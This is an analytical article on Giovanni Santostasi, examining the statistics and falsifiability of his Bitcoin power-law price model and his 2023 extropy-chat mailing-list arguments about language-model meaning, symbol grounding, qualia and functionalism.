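When Bitcoin's price is well above the trend line, it will almost certainly still be above it the next day, so thousands of daily prices contain far fewer independent observations. The Durbin–Watson statistic is about 2 when errors are independent and near 0 when they persist. For Santostasi and Perrenod's fit it is about 0.005, so their margin of error on the exponent, ±0.05, is probably much too small. The exponent also depends on the date from which time is counted. Baquero and Menezes found in their May 2026 paper that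 reasonable shifts in that date changed the exponent by nearly a factor of three.

That paper also weakens Santostasi's case against S-curves, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Baquero and Menezes added three such curves together to make an artificial price, and the four tests of scale invariance that Santostasi and Perrenod had used did not distinguish it from a power law. Baquero and Menezes also cite a 2024 study by Shelton, who found that the logarithm of time predicted Bitcoin's returns worse than a simple average did.

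Some of their results favour him. The power law forecast prices 12 to 24 months ahead better than every standard method they tried, although over one to three months, assuming no change in price worked better. In their later paper they built a test that allows for persistent deviations, and fixed every detail before running it on real prices. The test rejected constant growth, so Bitcoin's growth seems to have slowed. An exponent of 5.7 was consistent with the data, but so was every value they tried from 1.5 upwards. The test also no longer rejected constant growth when they allowed deviations more persistent than a random walk, a path in which shocks never fade.

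Even if growth has slowed, a power law is only one way to describe it. A Gompertz curve, which levels off at a ceiling, fits the record about equally well. In October 2026 Baquero and Menezes registered forecasts from five models, to be scored against future prices:

| Assumed trend | Long-run growth | Median forecast, end of 2030 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | Never slows | $1,011,000 | $194,000–4,791,000 |
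| Power law | Keeps slowing, never stops | $383,000 | $150,000–1,015,000 |
| Power law with added drift | Slows faster than a pure power law | $300,000 | $95,000–1,002,000 |
| Gompertz | Stops near $490,000 | $204,000 | $76,000–579,000 |
| Logistic | Stops near $79,000 | $85,000 | $39,000–183,000 |

They think even these intervals are probably too narrow. In their simulations, the power law and the Gompertz curve usually couldn't be told apart until the mid-2030s, about when Santostasi predicts bitcoin will reach $1 million.

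Santostasi himself seems to have moved towards this view. According to Baquero and Menezes, he and Perrenod also concluded in a second paper, released in October 2026, that the price record cannot distinguish the power law from rival growth laws.

### What would prove him wrong?

Santostasi accepts that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. A draft of his book listed several conditions that would falsify his, including a collapse in mining power and a reversal in adoption. In the interview he focused on two tests of the price.

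One is a floor about 60 per cent below the trend, which he said Bitcoin's price had never fallen below, even in the crash at the start of the Covid pandemic. He links it to the cost of mining, because miners stop selling when they would lose money. But Bitcoin's software makes mining easier when miners drop out, so the cost can fall with the price. He put the floor at about $55,000 in March 2026 and said something would be wrong if the price stayed below it for at least a couple of months.

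The price is now near that floor. The Italian Bitcoin site 21 Milioni di Chiacchiere reported on 24 November, in *Giovanni Santostasi* (2026), that the price had fallen from about $87,000 to $55,000. The floor rises with the trend, so his March figure would be about $69,000 by early December. A floor 60 per cent below Perly's trend line would be about $58,000. On 2 December the price was $59,818, below the first figure and just above the second. It was still $78,034 a month earlier, so his two months cannot have passed by either measure.

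His other test, which he considers probably the most sensitive, uses the local slope, the change in log price divided by the change in log time. Under a power law the slope should average n at every age, while under exponential growth it rises steadily. He says it has oscillated around six, and that a climb to seven, eight or nine would mean the power law no longer held. The measure is very noisy because a year is now a tiny step in log time. Over the 12 months to 2 December 2026, the slope was about −7.4. Telling an average of six from one of eight would take many years of price data.

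He also argues that if Bitcoin's price stopped following the power law in the future, this would not show that the law had been wrong. If an elephant's tusk stopped following the usual growth curve, he says, a scientist would conclude that the elephant was sick and keep the curve. That is reasonable because biologists have measured many healthy elephants, but there is only one Bitcoin, so nobody could check whether the law had failed or never existed.

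## What has he argued on the extropy-chat mailing list?

Santostasi's posts on extropy-chat are about minds. He argued that language models grasp meaning, and that experience depends on how a brain works rather than on the chemicals in it.

### The list and his part in it

More and Vita-More describe the movement's Extropy Institute, which Max More co-founded, as the first explicitly transhumanist organisation. The mailing list dates from the 1990s. According to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, members discussed life extension, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, cryptography and uploading minds to computers. Hal Finney, the first person to receive a Bitcoin transaction, was a frequent contributor. The official archive starts in October 2003. Older messages survive in separate collections, one of which ends about a year and a half earlier, according to a reader's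 comment on *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*.

Santostasi's known posts date from 9 to 26 April 2023. He must have started a little earlier, because on 9 April he reminded another member that they had already discussed the point, but no dated post shows that he was a long-standing contributor. His known posts are about meaning, colour and the brain, and none discusses AI risk or regulation.

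In the post *Why stop at glutamate?* (2023), Santostasi describes the pink-noise experiments and mentions his patent on the technique, which links the list member to the sleep researcher. He also writes that the device can improve memory, which is more than the trials have established.

### How the argument began

Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, list members were arguing about whether such a system could be conscious. In *LLM's cannot be concious*, Tymes (2023) argued that consciousness requires volition and initiative, whereas a language model only reacts. Jason Resch replied that brains and neurons also only react to stimuli.

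Gordon Swobe then turned the discussion to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols such as words become connected to what they stand for. On 30 March, in *GPT-4 on its inability to solve the symbol grounding problem*, Swobe (2023) asked GPT-4 to explain the significance of "the fact" that it could not solve this problem for itself. GPT-4 listed five weaknesses, including a lack of true understanding, and Swobe took the reply as an honest admission.

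But the question presupposed its answer. In *Language models are like mirrors* (2023), Resch put similar questions to a chatbot labelled LaMDA and got the opposite result. The chatbot replied that it understood words, had seen trees in photographs and films, and was conscious. Neither transcript is good evidence, because a chatbot's account of itself depends heavily on its training and on how the user words the question.

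Santostasi also thought that Swobe was using GPT-4 to confirm an existing belief. He suggested testing the model's understanding with a task instead, such as writing code that draws a fruit.

### Do words need referents?

Swobe argued that people understand each other because speaker and listener both have access to roughly the same referents, the objects or ideas that words stand for. A language model, on this argument, has access only to words, so they are empty symbols to it.

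On 13 April, in the same thread, Santostasi (2023) called this idea of a referent naive. He asked which of the roughly 7,500 varieties of apple, in different sizes and colours, the word "apple" refers to. The word also names a company, and people searching the web add "fruit" to separate the two. He added that words such as "love" and "dragon" refer to no physical object.

These examples do little to weaken Swobe's argument, because Swobe's definition already allowed a referent to be an idea. Swobe also pointed out that people mean something by "apple" even though philosophers have debated since Plato how one word can cover many different things.

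Santostasi's better argument was that people know an apple through relationships. They recognise one by its size compared with other things, its weight in the hand, its symmetry and the dent in the top. If knowing an apple consists only of knowing these relationships, a model that learns them from text has learned what the word means. He added that this would work even if apples and pears existed only in a fictional world.

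But an apple's weight in the hand is a relationship between the apple and a body, and a model trained only on text has only descriptions of that relationship. Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named the symbol grounding problem, develops this objection in *Vector Grounding?*. He accepts that language is a very powerful way to acquire meanings indirectly, since a person who already knows some words can learn others from definitions. But a dictionary is useless to a reader who knows none of the words in it, because each definition leads only to more unknown words, so some words must get their meaning from contact with the world.

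In the fictional world, a model could learn everything about how invented fruits relate to one another, and talk about them sensibly, without any of its words referring to a real fruit. Santostasi could fairly call that a kind of meaning, but it isn't yet the link between word and thing that Swobe was asking for.

### The apple and the pear

Santostasi had GPT-4 draw an apple and a pear in SVG, a format that describes pictures by coordinates. The apple's body was a red circle, and the pear's was a light green outline made of two curves. When he asked how it had distinguished the two, GPT-4's reply described the pear as having "a narrower top and a wider bottom". He offered this as proof that relationships between shapes are enough for meaning.

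The code does not draw that shape. The right-hand side of the pear is a quadratic Bézier curve, which bends towards a control point, here (70, 60). As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve passes through the points

x = 50 + 40t(1 − t)

y = 30 + 60t + 10t²

where y is measured downwards from the top of the picture. The outline is widest at t = ½, where x is 60 and y is 62.5. The left-hand side mirrors it, so the body is 20 units wide and 70 tall, comes to a point at both ends, and is widest slightly above the middle. It looks more like a leaf than a pear.

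GPT-4's explanation was right about pears but wrong about its own drawing. Language models have since become much better at drawing, so this mistake is weak evidence about what they can learn. The test still supports Santostasi on a narrower point, that GPT-4 had learned something about the shapes of apples and pears. It drew a round apple and an elongated pear without being shown a picture in the exchange.

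Swobe did not accept that this kind of success amounted to grounding. Resch had argued that GPT-4 had "overcome" the problem, though not solved it, by converting English into mathematical structures, such as the network of points and lines in a diagram. On 14 April Swobe (2023) answered that mathematics is another language whose symbols need referents. "Four", "4" and "IV" all stand for the same number, and replacing one with another does not require knowing what that number is. Swobe thought people grasp numbers directly, perhaps as Plato or Kant described, while GPT-4 only analyses patterns in how people use the symbols.

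The comparison with translation overlooks that a circle has roughly an apple's outline, whereas the French word "pomme" has nothing in common with an apple. Turning the word into a shape therefore takes some information about the object as well as about the word. The colour did not require this, because GPT-4's code contained the English word "red" and the web browser supplied the colour on the screen. The drawing also doesn't show whether GPT-4 experienced anything while producing it. Understanding what a circle is doesn't require picturing one, and a program can store a circle without understanding it.

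### Can a description convey redness?

Santostasi and Brent Allsop argued about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and mainly about colour, such as what seeing red is like. Allsop held that text can describe everything scientists observe about the brain, and everything a computer can simulate, but can never tell someone what redness is like. He concluded that redness must belong to some physical material in the brain, which a simulation would lack.

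Santostasi (2023), replying to Allsop on 13 April, agreed that reading a description of the brain would not make someone see red, but thought that nothing followed from this. He compared science to mapmaking, saying that nobody complains that the blue line for a river is not wet, and that a map is useful because it leaves things out. He also compared a scientific description to the blueprint of a car, which does not move but can be used by an engineer to build a car that does. Similarly, he argued, his DNA would not show anyone his experience of red, but it contains the code for building a person who would experience it.

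This is a good answer to the claim that science fails if it cannot convey redness, but a weaker one to Allsop's claim that redness depends on a particular substance. A car built from a blueprint still needs suitable materials, and a person built from Santostasi's DNA would have the same brain chemistry as he does, so both examples are compatible with Allsop's claim. Santostasi's example of flight is more useful to him. Aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings, which shows that engineers can sometimes reproduce what matters about a natural process in quite different materials. He and Allsop disagreed about whether experience is like flight in this respect.

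Santostasi then conceded that he was "ok with qualia being irreducible computation", which he suspected was what Allsop meant. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a computation irreducible if the only way to find its result is to run every step.

That would explain why nobody could predict an experience from a description of the brain, but not why text cannot convey the experience afterwards, since the result of an irreducible computation can be printed once a computer has found it. To explain that too, Santostasi would need to say that having an experience is being the system that runs the computation, rather than knowing its result.

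Resch came close to saying this. In a post of 18 April, Resch (2023) distinguished first-person knowledge, such as the pain of a bee sting, from third-person knowledge, such as the population of Paris, which people can share in words. He argued that someone could memorise a complete record of Alice's brain, or work through its computations in their head, without becoming Alice. Resch thought John Searle's argument against conscious computers overlooked this distinction. Searle noted that he would understand nothing by carrying out a program by hand, but in Resch's view a person running a mind by hand should not expect to share its point of view.

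### An experiment on colour

Allsop had asked whether a scientist could discover that one person's redness was like another's greenness. In reply, Santostasi proposed an experiment in which researchers would show 1,000 people a red screen and then a green one, and record their brain activity with scanners, EEG and perhaps implanted electrodes. They would train a neural network to associate the activity with the colours. They would then plot each response as a point, with activity in a region that responds mostly to red on one axis and activity in a region that responds mostly to green on the other. The points should form two clusters with some overlap, and from a new person's point the researchers could tell, with a calculable probability, which colour that person was looking at.

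If one person looked at red and the point landed deep in the green cluster, Santostasi would first recheck the equipment. If the result held up, unusual wiring might be turning red light into a green pattern. He would then stimulate the brain areas directly, because a correlation does not show what causes what. His group had manipulated slow waves during sleep for the same reason.

The experiment turns a vague question into one that a laboratory could work on, but it only partly answers Allsop's question. The unusual person might experience red as most people experience green, or might have ordinary red experiences produced by an unusual pattern. Asking the person would not help, because someone who had always seen red things that way would have learned to call the experience "red". Deciding between the two possibilities requires an assumption about whether the pattern determines the experience,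 which is what the two men disagreed about.

### Does it matter what a brain is made of?

Santostasi and Resch were both functionalists. Resch defined functionalism as the view that a mind is what a brain does, and that it doesn't matter what the parts are made of as long as they affect one another in the same way. He stressed that this doesn't deny that qualia exist. Allsop proposed instead that particular substances have particular qualities. Redness might be a property of glutamate and greenness a property of glycine, both chemicals that carry signals between neurons.

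Resch (2022), in *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, was already debating this argument with Allsop on the list a year earlier. In one of the functionalists' main arguments, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed, a surgeon replaces part of the brain with an artificial part that responds to every signal in the same way. If the material mattered, switching between the two parts might change a person's experience from red to something else. But the rest of the brain would receive identical signals, so the person would behave exactly the same and never report a change. Chalmers found that too implausible to accept. Someone who shares Allsop's view can reply that it would merely be surprising, or that no artificial part could reproduce the original's responses perfectly.

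Santostasi preferred evidence from real devices. In *Symbol Grounding*, on 24 April 2023, he pointed to implants that restore some vision to blind people by stimulating the visual cortex directly, and to an artificial visual cortex that researchers at Meta had made for robots. He argued that nobody working on these needed a substance with a quality of redness, and that colour was a pattern of activation, in effect a code.

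The implants show that people can have visual experiences without working eyes or optic nerves. But they stimulate living brain tissue, where neurons still signal with glutamate, so they don't test Allsop's idea. The robots use no glutamate, but nobody knows whether they experience colour. Allsop kept asking what result would prove the functionalists wrong, and a list of successful devices doesn't answer that.

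Two days later, Santostasi (2023), again in *Symbol Grounding*, gave his most detailed argument. When an electrical signal reaches the end of a neuron, it releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which drift across a small gap and trigger an electrical signal in the next neuron. He compared this to a telephone line with a break in it, where a loudspeaker plays the message across the gap to a microphone. The sound matters only because it carries the message, and in his view neurotransmitters likewise have no redness or sadness of their own.

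He tested this against the hardest case he could think of, the antidepressants known as SSRIs. These drugs leave more serotonin, another neurotransmitter, available between neurons, and many patients feel better on them, which might suggest that a chemical can be a mood. Against this he noted that:

- the drugs take a long time to work
- some patients respond well, while others do not respond or get worse
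- several different drugs have the same effect
- the drugs have many side effects.

The delay is the strongest of these points. If good mood were simply a matter of having more serotonin, raising it should work at once, so the improvement probably comes from slower changes that follow. The variety of drugs proves less than he thought, since they all block the reabsorption of the same chemical.

His other main example was the memory prosthesis developed by biomedical engineer Theodore Berger. It records signals from one part of the hippocampus, calculates the signals that the next part would normally produce, and delivers them as electrical pulses. As Santostasi said, it works without artificial neurotransmitters. This is good evidence that electronics can replace one step of the brain's signalling. But the neurons on either side of the device still use their own chemicals, and the researchers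 measured memory without measuring what remembering felt like.

Allsop had made the best objection earlier that day, in reply to Resch. Resch had argued that physics describes only how things behave, not what they are, so nothing distinguishes glutamate from glycine except behaviour. Allsop answered that this is true only of observation from outside. He said that people also know their own experience, which is physical, from the inside, and that glutamate might behave as it does because of the quality it has. Two people could then pick the same ripe strawberry and both call it red, with one experiencing redness and the other greenness.

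Santostasi's post quoted Resch's argument with approval and added examples of his own. One was Newton's F = ma, which relates mass to force and acceleration but leaves open what mass is. This doesn't answer Allsop, who accepts that physics works this way and objects that something is missing as a result. Neurons throughout the brain use glutamate, including many that have nothing to do with colour, so the carrier argument does count against glutamate as the specific source of redness. But it doesn't rule out the broader idea that matter has an inner nature that physics leaves out.

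### From brains to language models

Santostasi saw language models as further support for functionalism. They handle language, which he considered a hallmark of humanity, using only numbers in a matrix that play the role of connection strengths between neurons. Swobe thought Santostasi's real aim was to show that the models are conscious.

Functionalism alone would not show that. On Resch's definition, a machine has a human mind if it preserves the causal organisation of a human brain, which GPT-4 does not do. A functionalist can think that some other organisation is enough for consciousness, but would need a further argument to support that view.

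GPT-4's answers cannot supply that argument either. An impossibly large table could list the reply GPT-4 would give at every point in every possible conversation, and looking up the replies would produce the same text, including the apples and pears. Anyone who judges by the text alone must treat the table and the model alike, even though the table only retrieves stored entries. Judging by what happens inside requires an explanation of which inner processes matter, and the text cannot show whether that explanation is right. Allsop's request for a test is therefore a problem for every theory of consciousness, including Allsop's own.

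Giulio Tononi, one of Santostasi's co-authors on the 2016 sleep paper, proposed integrated information theory, which rejects functionalism. It ties consciousness to how strongly the physical parts of a system constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. According to the theory, consciousness depends on the hardware rather than the program, so a conventional computer has almost none even when it runs a perfect simulation of a conscious brain. Their work together on sleep does not mean that the two men agree about this.

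The debate went on without a resolution. In May 2023 Jason (2023), writing on another mailing list, complained that a discussion of consciousness there was as circular as the recent one on extropy-chat. In November 2025 Clark (2025), in *AI and Consciousness*, told extropy-chat about a paper on "self-referential" prompts, which ask a model to do a task, such as writing a poem about a cat, and also to observe the process of doing it. Clark called the method a sort of lie detector because AI companies train their models to deny being conscious. The method may well show that such denials are a product of training, but a model that describes its own experience could be drawing on the vast amount of human writing about inner life in its training data.

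No public argument of Santostasi's about language models after April 2023 has come to light.
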